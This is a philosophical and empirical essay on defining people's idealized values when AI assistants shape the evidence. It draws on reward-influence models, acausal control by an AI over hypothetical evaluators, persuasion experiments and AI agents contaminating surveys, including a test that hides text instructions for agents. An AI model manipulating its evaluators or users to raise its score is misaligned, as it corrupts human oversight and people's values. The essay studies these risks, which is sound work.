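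The contents of the file and the date are fixed before anyone launches the AI, so nothing the AI does later can change what Ines would have replied. The AI has to infer the laws of physics, the laptop's place in the universe, and what Ines would have written in reply to a question nobody asked her. To help it, Leake and Persson give it large collections of data from before and after the file was created. They also suggest letting it fetch more data as needed, for instance from the internet. It would then be using today's internet, much of which other AI systems may have written, as evidence about that Tuesday.

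QACI also takes Ines as she is on that Tuesday, so if she has spent five years talking to assistants, S includes their influence. The date can't easily be much earlier, because somebody has to create the file and be ready to sign an answer. The imaginary Ines may well ask her assistant for help with the question, unless somebody takes it away for the week.

### Which version of the person counts

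Defining an AI's goal by the contents of an envelope or a file ties it to what somebody would have said in one situation. Carroll and colleagues ask whose evaluation should count when the AI's own actions change the person evaluating. In their model, a person has a cognitive state, θ, at each step, which covers preferences, beliefs, emotions and anything else that affects how they evaluate things. Each θ has its own reward function, R_θ. The AI's actions can change both the world and θ. They measure influence by comparing how θ develops with how it would have developed if the AI had always done nothing.

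One of their examples, adapted from the philosopher Derek Parfit, shows how odd the results can be. Derek's greatest ambition is to be a poet, even if it won't make him happy. He isn't pursuing this ambition, but his AI assistant could motivate him to. Once he is a poet, he will hate it. An AI that follows Derek's original preferences will push him into poetry and keep him there, even though he is miserable and no longer wants to be a poet.

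Carroll and colleagues compare eight notions of what an AI should aim at.

| Notion | Whose evaluation counts | What can go wrong |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Real-time reward | The person as they are at each moment | It can pay to change people so that they are easier to please |
| Final reward | The person as they are at the end | The AI may do anything that the person ends up approving |
| Initial reward | The person as they were at the start | Old mistakes become permanent, and Derek becomes an unhappy poet |
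| Natural shifts reward | The person as they would have been at each moment without the AI | The AI can't help people's values improve, and Derek may still become a poet |
| Constrained real-time reward | The person at each moment, provided the AI leaves their development unchanged | Often the AI can do little or nothing |
| Myopic reward | The person now, looking one step ahead | The AI is less capable, and clickbait can still pay |
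| Privileged reward | One version of the person, chosen as the correct one | Somebody has to choose it |
| ParetoUD | Every version the person could become, none of whom may be worse off than if the AI did nothing | Often only doing nothing qualifies |

Each notion either allows influence that people have reason to object to or makes the AI too cautious to be very useful. This is because different versions of a person can disagree about what the AI should do, as Bob does with the conspiracy theorist he could become. A rule based on only one version's views can allow things that another finds terrible. ParetoUD gives each version a veto, which in Bob's case leaves the AI doing nothing.

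Natural shifts reward is the closest of the eight to the envelope that people fill in when they never switch the machine on. At time t it weights each version of the person by the probability P(θ_t = θ | the AI does nothing). If Charlie, the user of the therapy chatbot, was going to outgrow his unhealthy patterns of thought anyway, the AI goes by the Charlie who has outgrown them. But the objective includes no process of improvement, so if Charlie would have got worse without the chatbot, the AI has to go by the worse Charlie.

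Privileged reward can include such a process, and Carroll and colleagues list Yudkowsky's coherent extrapolated volition as an example. They see nothing wrong with this notion if someone picks a reward function that leads to good behaviour, which they consider hard in complex settings. They also object that pursuing the privileged version's wishes can turn the person into someone else, as it does with Derek. This objection seems weaker against idealized values, because an idealized Derek would presumably have a view about whether to become a miserable poet. The model can't represent that view directly because its reward functions don't score changes from one cognitive state to another, a limitation they acknowledge. The model also includes only states that the person can reach, which may leave out the ideal ones that Firth and Yudkowsky had in mind.

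The paper assumes that the AI knows everyone's reward functions and how they change. Carroll and colleagues think this strengthens their conclusion, because choosing between versions of a person stays hard even with perfect information. That is fair, but the assumption also means their model doesn't help the AI find out what Charlie would have wanted without the chatbot. Nobody has observed this if Charlie has been using the chatbot for three years.

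### What people conclude, or what they would have concluded

Christiano later moved away from goals that refer to hypothetical people. He doubted that an AI capable of gaining power could reason about anything as abstract as his 2012 definition. He also worried that the simulated people would be so unlike real ones that they might reach bad conclusions. He came to prefer defining values by what people conclude in the real world, while the AI keeps them safe and leaves them free to deliberate as they like. The AI would then mostly have to make predictions about people living ordinary lives, which it should be good at.

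Taken literally, the goal "whatever people actually conclude" rewards an AI for corrupting their deliberations. In Christiano's first attempt at a remedy, people look back at regular intervals, say every hour, and estimate how much of what they value was lost in the way they changed, from 0% to 100%. The AI's utility is the product of the fractions that survive each hour and a final score that wiser people give at the end. Multiplying matters because an AI might murder somebody and replace them with a robot accomplice. The accomplice would report no loss for every later hour, but a single hour at zero makes the whole product zero.

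The product is also very sensitive to slow losses, if anyone notices them. A citizen who lost 0.01% of what she valued every hour would have less than 0.02% of it left after ten years. But if the assistants moved her from 70 to 40 on the care scale over those ten years, she would shift by only about 0.0003 points an hour and would very likely report no loss.

Someone in the discussion similarly worried that an AI could make small hidden changes that add up. Christiano hoped that tampering large enough to corrupt people's final judgment would get a local score near zero. He said this required the people doing the checking, with whatever help they have, to understand anything relevant that the AI understands, and that he spent most of his time on how to achieve that understanding. He also noted that people far along in the process might discover an early mistake and keep quiet, because if it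 were corrected they would never have existed.

This approach deliberately gives up metaphysical independence, because people's actual conclusions depend on what AI does to them while they deliberate. In exchange, one can eventually observe V, because if the deliberation goes well, the citizens finish it and say what they want.

A participant in the same thread thought Christiano was giving up too much. An AI may start with a very poor idea of its goal and act on it badly. If the goal is the result of a hypothetical process isolated from the AI, the AI's bad behavior can't change that result, and the AI will correct itself as it works out the result more precisely. Actual reflection has no such protection, because an early error can change the people doing the reflecting. Suppose the planning system starts with a guess of 40 and closes the colleges that train carers. The system can discover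 its mistake and reopen them if a dated definition fixes V at 60. But if V is what the citizens conclude after twenty years with hardly any human carers, they may conclude that 40 was right.

The participant granted that living people might not survive an AI that acts too vigorously on bad early guesses. Defining a hypothetical process well enough to use might also be harder than keeping actual reflection stable for a while.

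How far an AI can correct itself also depends on what data it still has. Christiano's 2012 proposal stores recordings of the person's brain, so more computing power can bring the AI closer to the answer. Nobody has such recordings of the citizens of years ago, so a system estimating what they would have valued has only the same sources as the government, however long it calculates.

### Influence without contact

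An isolated process can still depend on the AI, because the people inside it may think about the AI. A participant in *formalizing value extrapolation* called this a danger of "acausal control", meaning that the AI could affect the result without sending any signal to those people.

Two unconnected calculators will both show 56 for 7 × 8. If one of them could choose its answer, it would be choosing for both. An AI is in a similar position when a hypothetical process contains a copy of it. Suppose the idealized citizens are deciding between 40 and 60, and they run a copy of the planning system to see what it would do with each answer. The copy provides excellent care when given 40 and poor care when given 60, so the citizens reasonably answer 40. The real system never communicated with them, but its tendency to do badly at 60 determined their answer. A system that understood this would have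 a reason to have that tendency.

One reply in *formalizing value extrapolation* was that the hypothetical process should take no input and shouldn't run the AI inside it. The people in the process would have to keep other dangerous AI systems out of their simulations anyway. The participant who had raised the worry accepted this, but expected the simulated people to relax the rule once they felt competent to do so. Christiano, however, wanted them to be free to simulate the AI. His process outputs a number that the AI tries to maximize, and the simulated people can watch the AI's reasoning before they choose the number, which lets them reward or punish its behaviour in detail. If the number didn't depend on anything the AI did, the AI would have nothing to aim at. So the AI has to be able to affect its score without affecting how the people decide what deserves a high score, which is hard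 to ensure when the same people set the score and decide what deserves a high one.

Comparing the silent and talking histories doesn't detect this kind of influence, because the planning system has the same code in both. The idealized citizens see the same behaviour from its copy in each history, so they give the same answer. V still depends on what the system is like, even though it doesn't depend on anything the system has done.

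The problem is smaller when V serves only as a baseline, because the citizens' question can then be which care they would want for their parents, with no mention of the planning system. Unlimited computing power could bring the problem back, since people who run enough programs may run the planning system by accident. A rule against running AI systems would help, but it would also deprive the citizens of a tool for thinking. Leake and Persson consider the related precaution of combining the scorings from different hypotheses by a bargaining rule that makes it harder for one hypothesis to threaten another. Ines can't run next year's AI on her laptop, but her reply is defined mathematically, and evaluating it could involve working out what that AI would do.

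## Whether there is one answer to what people would value on reflection

The care example has so far treated V as a single number, 60, which the government may or may not discover. But there may be no such number. Suppose a couple had three daughters and nobody recorded the eldest's birth weight. She still weighed something, and we might find the figure in an old diary. However, if the couple picked their daughters' names on a whim, perhaps nothing about them settles whether they would have called a fourth daughter Clara or Ruth, in which case we couldn't find the answer in a diary or anywhere else.

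AI assistants' influence on surveys and records can make it hard to know what people would value on reflection (V). But if some parts of V have no definite answer, better evidence won't supply one, and the assistants didn't cause that gap.

### Galaxy Joe and the novel

A thought experiment in *On the limits of idealized values* removes lack of knowledge as an obstacle. Carlsmith suspects that a being with full information would need far more than a human brain, so he imagines "galaxy Joe", a version of himself with a brain the size of a galaxy. Galaxy Joe's ideal world consists of light bouncing around tiny mirrored machines, which compute something he can't explain to a human. He says it's a bit like happiness and mentions abstract jazz, but it probably isn't conscious. Ordinary Joe could create a world of happy puppies instead, but galaxy Joe tells him that would be a ridiculous mistake.

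Joe knows exactly what he would want after this procedure, because galaxy Joe tells him. He still has to decide whether galaxy Joe has seen something precious or has become something alien. The altruist knows that reading the novel would make him an egoist, and he faces the same kind of choice.

One test Carlsmith considers is whether the persuasion would have worked regardless of its content. If an assistant could have made the citizens fond of human carers just as easily by being as charming about them, that counts against its influence. The novel passes because it works only through its content. But people's love of their home town fails the test, since they would have loved a different town if they had grown up there, and few of us want reflection to remove that love.

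### Trouble with each way of choosing a procedure

Carlsmith considers specifying P by ignoring the person's attitudes, by using her current attitudes, or by using the attitudes she would have after idealization. He finds problems with all three.

Full information is his best candidate for a procedure that ignores her attitudes. If she knows every fact, no later discovery can show her that she decided too soon. But she has to learn the facts in some order, and the order may affect how she weighs them. A citizen who nurses her dying father, and then reads how rarely care machines drop anyone, may dismiss the figures as true but beside the point. Had she read them first, she might have spent those weeks thinking that a machine would be gentler, even though she would have ended up with the same facts.

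The facts also don't settle how she should weigh her wish for a human hand to hold against her wish not to burden her children. She could borrow standards of reasoning from physics, where people can check the answers and simple theories often turn out to be true. Carlsmith asks why those standards should carry over to a subject with no independent answers to check. He also wonders how much authority the result of reflection deserves when reflection changes somebody so much. For example, it would be strange to let a vast mind that began as an ant decide what the ant truly values.

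One advantage of letting people's present attitudes pick the procedure is that the standard remains their own. But people can be as torn about how to reflect as about what to want. Carlsmith imagines that Bob, who has to set up a kind of parliament for his competing moral views, designs it differently depending on the weather or what he ate for breakfast. This option also requires an explanation of why a desire about desires, like Harriet's, should outrank other desires. And it implies that people can't be wrong about procedures. Yet some would happily choose one that locks in their current beliefs. Others would choose one that looks sensible, find that it makes them give up something they treasure, and reasonably blame the procedure.

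Choosing a procedure for reflection by asking what people would choose if they were wiser is circular, like choosing the best voting system by a vote under the best voting system. We could instead accept any procedure that people endorse after going through it, but this test is too easy to pass. Someone brainwashed into maximizing paperclips may well endorse the brainwashing afterward. Extra checks don't help much, because their details seem arbitrary. If we consult ten copies of a person who have thought for a thousand years, we could just as well consult a hundred copies, or let them think for a billion years.

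A commenter on Carlsmith's essay proposed that people idealize their values in small steps, with each version of a person approving the next. People might first imagine themselves free of the risk of extinction, and let those calmer selves decide how to go on. This seems the most practical suggestion, though the commenter expected it to lose its value once the steps had fixed the most obvious problems. The commenter also thought even an early step could shift the balance between someone's conflicting desires.

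Carlsmith concludes that people have to choose, at least in part, which hypothetical selves to listen to. A friend of his was distressed that his own idealized self might be like Voldemort. Carlsmith replies that the friend can refuse to follow that self.

### Why idealize at all

Enoch (2005), in *Why idealize?*, questions why we should idealize desires at all. If you want to know the time, you have reason to charge your watch's battery, because a working watch tracks the time more reliably. But if the time were whatever your watch read, a dying watch would be right too, and you would no longer have that reason to charge it. Similarly, if a person's desires are what make things good for her, it's unclear why we should improve her desires before consulting them.

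Sobel (2009), in *Subjectivism and Idealization*, describes a dilemma for people who think that value comes from desire. They have a natural reason to go by actual desires, but actual desires give hopeless answers. Idealized desires give better answers, but according to Enoch, the obvious reason to prefer them is that they track something that was already valuable.

Sobel's reply starts with a careful test of which ice cream somebody likes best. The testers have her clean her palate between flavours, and they vary the order so that the taste of toothpaste doesn't always spoil the same one. They needn't have any view about which flavour ought to win, because they only want her to respond to the ice cream as it is. Sobel thinks information likewise helps people's desires respond to things as they are, because someone who wants a thing under a false impression is, in a sense, not wanting *that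 thing*. Alfred, for example, wants happiness for a puppy that doesn't exist. Enoch rejected this defence in *Idealizing Still Not Off the Hook*.

I find Sobel's reply convincing, but it justifies only the steps in P that give people a more accurate picture of their options.

It supports letting citizens find out what it is like to be washed by a machine, but it does not obviously support Yudkowsky's step of making people more like the people they wish they were.

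A government that uses V only as a baseline can give Enoch a more modest answer. It uses V to judge the assistants, so it has a reason to correct any falsehoods they may have spread. But that purpose doesn't settle every detail of P, such as how long people should reflect.

### Whether one person could take in every option

Sobel's defence requires people to be able to form an accurate picture of all their options, which he had himself doubted. In *Full Information Accounts of Well-Being* (1994), he argued that the full-information approach is unworkable. For example, to compare all your possible first kisses, an ideal adviser would have to know what each would be like for you, but after the first few the adviser is no longer someone who has never kissed anyone. Wiping the adviser's memory between kisses would restore the innocence, but the adviser may then judge differently at different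 times, and those judgments would have to be combined somehow.

Rosati (1995) made a related argument about character, which Norlin (1995) explains in a review. It concerns someone choosing between a life of sympathetic attention to others and a life of resolute obtuseness. To appreciate either life fully, a normal person must already be a certain sort of person. An adviser who could appreciate both would have to be so changeable that it had no personality of its own on which to base a preference. Rosati also doubted that people would care what the adviser wanted. For example, a tactless man who lacks empathy may be unmoved by an empathetic adviser's wish that he stop telling his friends their faults.

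The choice between nurses and machines is partly like this. After ten years with machines, an old woman may find it intolerable to wait for anybody, whereas if she had spent those years with nurses, their gossip might be what she most looked forward to. It isn't obvious who could compare the two lives without already having preferences formed by one of them.

Norlin objects that Rosati shows only that such an adviser is hard to imagine. "Full information" could also mean everything that the person herself can know. *Against utilitarianism*, an outline of Sobel's argument, rejects his demand that the ideal judge never make a mistake, since no way of judging lives could meet it. These replies make an ideal adviser more feasible, but somebody must then decide which experiences the adviser may skip and how much error to allow, and different decisions could give different values of V.

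### "Would" and "might"

Suppose P does not specify the order in which citizens learn the facts, and they settle at 62 in some orders and 48 in others. Is it true that they *would* settle above 50?

In the philosopher Robert Stalnaker's 1968 theory of conditionals, either the citizens would settle above 50 if they went through P, or they would not. To evaluate the claim, we take the possible situations in which they go through P and look at the one most like the actual situation, where they either settle above 50 or don't. David Lewis disagreed in his 1973 book *Counterfactuals*. He allowed several situations to tie for most similar, and a "would" claim then has to hold in all of them. If the citizens finish at 62 in some and 48 in others, it's false that they would settle above 50 and also false that they would not, though it's true that they might and that they might not.

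Stalnaker's view helps the government less than it seems to, because he accepted that such ties can arise and held that it is then indeterminate which answer is true. The government could be sure that one of the two answers is correct, but nothing would determine which one.

Alan Hájek goes further in his manuscript *Most Counterfactuals Are False*. If you had tossed a fair coin, it might have landed tails, so it's false that it would have landed heads. Hájek thinks most ordinary claims about what would have happened are false for the same reason, because chance plays some part nearly everywhere. If he is right, "they would settle above 50" is probably false even when P specifies the order of every leaflet, since chance affects brains too. Many philosophers deny that such tiny chances make so much ordinary speech false. The government can avoid the dispute by asking about probability. "They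 would have a 99% chance of settling above 50" can still be true, and it is good enough to act on. If the chance were only 55%, though, it would be odd to call the result what the citizens would value.

### Counting only what every admissible procedure delivers

A natural response is to consider a set of procedures instead of looking for the one correct procedure. Let 𝒜 be the set of *admissible* procedures, those that can reasonably be said to improve people's judgment. A claim is part of V only if P(S) supports it for every P in 𝒜. If every P(S) rejects the claim, V rejects it too. If the P(S) differ on the claim, there is no fact about what the citizens would value on that point.

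Philosophers often treat vague words this way. A man with no hair is bald wherever we draw the line, but whether a man with thin hair is bald depends on the line. A commenter on *Against utilitarianism* similarly suggested that two lives are incomparable if equally plausible informed versions of a person would rank them differently. *On the limits of idealized values* also recommends tolerating some indeterminacy. Carlsmith's possible idealized selves may disagree about a great deal, but none of the remotely plausible ones wants to spend his resources eating bricks.

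Suppose there are three admissible procedures in the care example, and all of them start from the citizens on the chosen date before the assistants:

| Procedure | Neglecting old people | A machine as an old person's companion | Preference for human carers |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A year of facts and discussion | Unacceptable | Acceptable if no human is free | 60 |
| The same year, plus a month in a home run by machines | Unacceptable | Good in itself | 44 |
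| The same year, after which people drop any desire they wish they didn't have | Unacceptable | Unacceptable | 72 |

The last group differs because many of them had wanted machines to sit with their parents so that they could visit less often, and they were ashamed of it.

Under the agreement rule, V forbids neglect but gives no answer about machine companionship. It puts the preference for human carers between 44 and 72, which rules out handing everything to machines, but there is no fact about whether the preference is above the government's threshold of 50. Even if the government could run all three procedures on the right people, it would get only the results in this table, so the lack of an answer isn't due to ignorance.

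Averaging the three numbers requires a rule for counting procedures, and people can disagree about that rule as well. The average is about 59, which looks like a reason to hire carers, but it would drop to 49.5 if somebody split the month in the machine-run home into six slightly different versions, each giving 44.

### Who decides what is admissible

Requiring agreement between procedures protects V from the quirks of any one of them, but people still have to decide which procedures belong in 𝒜. In the talking history, those people have spent years with the assistants, and they may dismiss shame about leaving one's mother with a machine as an old prejudice and exclude the procedure that relies on it. The remaining two both allow machine companionship when no human is free, so V now allows it. In the silent history, where the government started from the same citizens and applied the same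 rule, people may exclude the month in the machine-run home because they distrust it. Their remaining procedures give 60 and 72, so under V the government should hire carers.

Adding a procedure to 𝒜 can remove verdicts from V but never add any. An assistant aiming to escape criticism could therefore encourage people to accept more procedures for reflection, without having to persuade anyone that machine care is good. Suppose the citizens of the silent history came to accept that a year of talking with an assistant is as good as a year of talking with neighbours, and that this procedure gives 45. They would lose their verdict in favour of hiring carers, though neglect would still be forbidden.

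How serious this is depends on whether there are facts about which procedures are admissible. If there are, the assistants have only led people to misjudge those facts. If Carlsmith is right that people partly have to choose which procedures to accept, their choice helps determine what V is, so the assistants can change V itself by influencing that choice.

The government could admit every procedure that the citizens of either history would accept. In the example, this readmits all three procedures, so V still forbids neglect and still does not settle the threshold. But the government exists in only one of the histories, so to apply the rule it would have to work out which procedures its citizens would have accepted without the assistants. The old surveys recorded people's views on who should care for their parents, not how they would want to think about the question.

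## How AI reaches the people, texts and deliberations that supply the evidence

The assistants in the care example reach nearly everyone by assumption. Researchers have partly measured how far real AI systems have got into the sources that a government would consult.

Evidence is *AI-shaped* if it would have been different had AI systems not influenced its source. Suppose a woman who would once have answered 70 on the care survey now answers 40. She may now want something different for her parents. Or she may still want them handled gently, but her assistant has convinced her that machines are gentler. Or she may have had a chatbot fill in the survey. The government sees 40 in every case, but her values have changed only if she wants something different for her parents. If she also left a comment, her assistant may have changed only its wording.

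### Writing assistants that take a side

Jakesch, Bhat and colleagues (2023), in *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views*, asked 1,506 people in the United States to write at least five sentences on whether social media is good for society. A third of them wrote alone. The others had an assistant built on GPT-3, an early OpenAI language model, which suggested how to continue whenever they paused and had been secretly instructed to argue for one side. In early tests, the assistant drifted toward the writer's view when the writer argued strongly, so the researchers added a second instruction just before the writer's latest sentence.

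People whose assistant favoured social media were about twice as likely as people writing alone to argue that it is good for society. The assistant that criticized social media had an equally large effect in the other direction. Convenience explained some of the effect, since the people who finished fastest followed the assistant most. But the effect was still about half as large among those who took four to six minutes, and participants wrote 63% of their sentences without accepting any suggestion.

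People may not believe what they write for $1.50, so the researchers also surveyed their attitudes afterwards. Of those who wrote alone, 35% said social media was good for society, compared with 45% of those whose assistant had praised it. Both assistants moved the survey answers by about a fifth of a standard deviation, which psychologists usually call a small effect. The survey came at the end of the same short session, so nobody knows whether the shift lasted until the next day.

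Participants mostly failed to notice the assistant's bias. Even when it argued against their view, more than half agreed that its suggestions were balanced and reasonable.

The researchers didn't ask people for their opinion before the task, because they didn't want anyone to feel committed to it. Instead, they asked at the end what people had thought beforehand, and the assistants had shifted those answers too, by 14% of a standard deviation. If a government tried to avoid the assistants' influence by asking citizens what they used to think about elderly care, those answers could be shifted as well.

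Some of the same researchers fixed this weakness in a follow-up, Williams-Ceci, Jakesch and colleagues' *Biased AI Writing Assistants Shift Users' Attitudes on Societal Issues* (*Science Advances*, 2026). Dolan (2026) describes its two experiments in *AI autocomplete suggestions covertly change how users think about important topics*. In the first, 1,485 people wrote about standardized testing in schools. Those whose assistant suggested text in favour of the tests ended up nearly half a point more favourable to them, on a five-point scale, than people who wrote alone. This was true even of the 30% or so who never accepted a suggestion. A third group, who read a list of the assistant's arguments before writing, shifted less than those who used the assistant.

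In the second experiment, the researchers recorded the opinions of 1,097 people weeks before the writing task. The topics were the death penalty, voting rights for felons, genetically modified organisms and fracking. People who used a biased assistant moved from their earlier position toward the assistant's, while the control group did not move. Warning people about the bias, before or after they wrote, did not change how far they moved. Again, the researchers measured only the short-term effect.

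All these assistants were instructed to take a side. Jakesch and colleagues say they deliberately chose a strong manipulation to find out what such tools *could* do. An ordinary assistant that picked up a mild preference for care machines during training would presumably influence each user less, but it might influence many more users, and always in the same direction.

### Conversations meant to persuade

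Chatbots that argue openly have a larger effect, at least for a while. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) reports three experiments in which 76,977 British adults each talked to one of 19 language models. The model argued for an assigned position on one of 707 political issues, and participants rated their agreement from 0 to 100 before and after the conversation, which lasted nine minutes on average. Models told only to be as persuasive as possible moved people by 8.3 points relative to a control group, while models told to supply facts and evidence moved them by 10.6.

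Personalization and computing power had smaller effects than some people feared. Giving a model personal information about the person it was talking to added less than half a point. A tenfold increase in the computing power behind a model was associated with a gain of about 1.6 points, less than the gap between two versions of GPT-4o that differed in their final stage of training.

When the researchers followed up one month later with people who had talked to GPT-4o, 36% to 42% of the original effect remained.

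*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared AI with human persuaders and followed up much later. The humans included ordinary survey workers, winners of an online persuasion tournament, professional door-to-door fundraisers, and 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions. The debaters chose the topics, had three weeks' notice and were paid to prepare. Relative to a control group that chatted with an AI about something non-political, the debaters moved people by 8.3 points and AI moved them by about 14. When the researchers made the AI write as slowly and briefly as a human, its advantage over the debaters disappeared, so most of that advantage seems to have come from how much material the AI could fit into a conversation.

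In a September 2026 follow-up, 2,782 participants rated their opinions again, between 5 and 10 months after the conversation and mostly close to 10 months. Among these people, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9 (95% confidence interval 0.4 to 3.3). The human persuaders' effect had fallen from 7.3 points to 0.4, which is indistinguishable from zero.

In a separate experiment, people talked to an AI or a fundraiser about the charity Save the Children, or had a neutral chat, and could then donate any part of a £1 bonus. Compared with the neutral chat, the AI raised donations by 21 pence per person and the fundraisers by about 7. When the researchers offered people a new chance to donate four and a half months later, neither had a detectable effect.

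The government in the care example can take little reassurance from this. A single conversation, even with a machine arguing as persuasively as it can, leaves a shift of about two points after most of a year. The surveys fell by 30, but the citizens had years of conversations. If each one caused a permanent shift of 1.9 points and the effects simply added up, sixteen would take the average from 70 to 40. There is no evidence that effects do add up like this. People might get bored with an argument they have already heard, or they might take it more seriously each time a new source repeats it. None of these experiments tested repeated exposure, so the two-point result is compatible with a large cumulative influence and with hardly any.

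The participants in these trials also went home to people who disagreed with what the AI had told them, which may be part of why the effects faded. In the care example, the assistants that citizens use at home agree with one another.

The trials also can't measure how far everyday AI use had already moved both the treatment and control groups. Hackenburg and colleagues note that hundreds of millions of people talk to general-purpose chatbots every week, including about politics. Participants in either group may already use AI every day, so the trials measure only the effect of one extra conversation. Measuring the effect of everyday use would require a comparison with people who use AI much less, or withholding AI from some participants for long enough to matter.

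The evidence is mixed on whether the AI changed opinions only by teaching people things, which would move them toward what they would think with full information. Information was clearly what persuaded people, but in the 2025 experiments the methods that made models more persuasive also tended to make them less accurate. In 2026, the number of checkable claims a persuader made predicted the shift in opinion better than the number of *accurate* claims did. People were also bad at telling which claims were wrong.

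### What people write and how they talk

A government could read citizens' letters to officials, complaints about care homes or articles by geriatric nurses instead of using surveys. Much new writing of this kind includes some AI-generated text.

Researchers can detect when the vocabulary of a whole body of writing changes, even though they usually can't tell whether a machine wrote a given sentence. *Delving into LLM-assisted writing in biomedical publications through excess vocabulary* (Kobak et al., 2024) develops one way to do this by counting words. The method resembles how epidemiologists estimate deaths in a pandemic, by comparing the number of deaths with the number expected from earlier years. If a word that language models overuse suddenly appears far more often than its past trend predicts, some of the extra uses probably come from language models.

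Words also become popular for other reasons. Use of *mitogenome*, for example, rose sharply in 2016, mostly because of a single journal about mitochondrial DNA. Kobak and colleagues left the word out of one of their charts because it didn't represent biomedical writing as a whole.

The highest recent estimate comes from *Most biomedical publications show signs of LLM-assisted writing* (2026), which applies a word-frequency method to the full text of open-access biomedical papers. It estimates that by the end of 2025, 89% of them contained an excess of the vocabulary associated with language models. Because this figure counts papers, one in which a model rewrote a single paragraph could count as much as one that a model wrote entirely.

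Biomedical researchers write in a second language more often than most people do, which gives them good reason to want help. Estimates for other kinds of writing are lower, but they are also older. *Computational Approaches to Understanding Large Language Model Impact on Writing* (2025) reports what Liang and colleagues found in four kinds of documents from January 2022 to September 2024. By late 2024, AI had helped with about 18% of the text in American consumers' complaints about financial companies, up to 24% in corporate press releases, nearly 14% in United Nations press releases, and just under 10% in job advertisements from small firms. Growth seemed to level off during 2024, though the researchers couldn't tell whether people had stopped adopting the tools or the tools had become harder to detect.

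The complaints here come closest to evidence about values, because a complaint records what someone minds. Imagine a man who complains that his mother's care home left her alone for a whole afternoon. He asks an assistant to make the letter sound more professional, and it adds a paragraph about staffing ratios. He is still angry about the afternoon, but an official who reads a thousand such letters may conclude that the public cares about staffing ratios. *How AI Writing Assistance Distorts Perceptions of AI Users and Their Opinions* (2026) addresses how readers perceive writers who have used AI, and how they perceive those writers' opinions. Readers can get these wrong even if the writers' opinions haven't changed.

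Speech is harder to attribute to a machine, since most people don't consult one while speaking. Yakura and colleagues, in *Empirical Evidence of Large Language Model's Influence on Human Spoken Communication* (2024), analysed more than a million hours of recorded speech from before and after OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022. They found that spontaneous use of words typical of ChatGPT rose measurably after the release, and concluded that people had absorbed the model's vocabulary. Geng, Chen and colleagues, in *The Impact of Large Language Models in Academia* (2024), compared more than 30,000 machine learning papers with 1,000 conference talks. They found that the same kind of words, such as "significant", became more common in both, although they described the effect on speech as only beginning to emerge.

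If people now use AI's characteristic words in their own writing, an excess of those words in the word counts no longer shows that a machine wrote the text. This matters little for whether the evidence is AI-shaped, because the text would have been different without AI either way.

But these measurements don't cover what people want. A nurse who has started to call her work "pivotal" instead of "important" may hold exactly the same views on machine care as before.

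### Group discussions with AI taking part

A citizens' assembly is probably the closest a government can come to running an idealization procedure on real people, because it gives members information, time, and other people to argue with. But if an AI system helps run the assembly, it also helps produce the result that the government wants to use as evidence.

Tessler and colleagues (2024) trained an AI mediator for discussions of this kind. Each participant wrote down an opinion on a political question, and the mediator drafted a statement meant to express the views the group shared. The participants criticized the draft, and the mediator revised it. Participants preferred its statements to those written by human mediators, and their views often moved closer together afterwards.

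People's views did change, but the AI mediator may not have been the cause, since people who read one another's opinions can converge without a mediator. Isolating its effect requires comparing groups that had the mediator with groups that exchanged the same opinions and criticisms without it.

A mediator could also influence the outcome without changing anyone's mind. In an assembly on elderly care, the same 80% of members might be willing to sign either "Human carers should lead, with machines to help them" or "Machines should do the routine work, with human carers on call". Both fairly state common ground, but they imply quite different budgets. If the mediator happens to draft the second, the government will read it as the assembly's view. Asking members whether they felt fairly represented wouldn't reveal the problem, because they would truthfully say yes.

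Argyle, Bail and colleagues (2023), in *Leveraging AI for democratic discourse*, tested a more modest kind of help, an assistant that suggested how to phrase messages. They paired people for online conversations about a divisive political topic and gave the assistant to one person in some pairs. People whose partner had the assistant reported a better conversation, and both people became more willing to let political opponents express and defend their views. Their positions on policy did not change.

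This result deserves as much attention as the large effects from the persuasion trials. An AI system took part in arguments about a subject people care about without changing their policy views. The obvious explanation is that it was used to improve the conversation rather than to win the argument. The result suggests that evidence from AI-assisted discussion isn't automatically biased toward a policy.

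However, willingness to let opponents speak is an attitude about how people should settle disagreements. Citizens who become more willing to let opponents speak may also accept different procedures for reflection, and that change wouldn't be visible in their policy views, which stayed the same.

### Surveys that machines fill in

AI can also take the place of human respondents. In 2025 the political scientist Sean Westwood built an AI agent that could take online surveys by itself. It gave coherent answers and passed his tests for inattentive or artificial respondents. This showed that AI agents could contaminate online surveys, but not how often they do.

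In *Estimating the threat of AI-agent responding across online survey platforms*, Zhang, Walatka and colleagues (2026) tried 12 tests and kept the five that detected AI agents without flagging many humans. One recorded how respondents typed. Another hid an instruction in transparent text, which a person can't see but a program reads and may follow. A third asked questions that people generally can't answer well, so a good answer suggests an AI agent.

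To find out how often real humans fail, they had 211 people take the survey in person. They then ran it on seven commercial platforms.

| Where the respondents came from | Respondents | Failed at least one of the five tests |
| --- | --- | --- |
| In person | 211 | 2.4% |
| Prolific | 200 | 6.0% |
| Verasight | 105 | 8.6% |
| CloudResearch Connect | 205 | 10.8% |
| Cint Theorem | 76 | 11.8% |
| Clickworker | 105 | 14.3% |
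| Qualtrics | 102 | 19.6% |
| Amazon Mechanical Turk | 100 | 41.0% |

The samples are small, and the difference between Prolific and the in-person group was not statistically significant. Some of those who failed may have been humans who looked things up or pasted in text. Still, the gap between the best and worst platforms is too large to be due to chance.

Agents that pass every test would not appear in the table. Zhang and colleagues asked an expert who knew all the tests to build such an agent, and the tests never detected it. But it took almost three times as long as a human and cost $6.23 to run on a survey that paid $1, so anyone using it to earn the payment would lose money. A campaign trying to change the government's mind about care machines might still be willing to pay $6.23, because it would want to influence the results rather than earn the payment.

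They also found that the suspicious responses changed a result. One question asked how ethical it is to use AI to complete surveys, and respondents who failed the tests rated it much more acceptable. The average rating on Mechanical Turk was 2.33, compared with 0.86 among people tested in person. After the researchers removed the suspicious responses, the Mechanical Turk average fell to 1.22, which was no longer significantly different from the in-person figure. A reader of the original numbers might have thought that attitudes to AI were softening. In the care survey, if 41% of the respondents were agents that answered 10 and the rest were citizens who averaged 60, the government would see an average of about 40.

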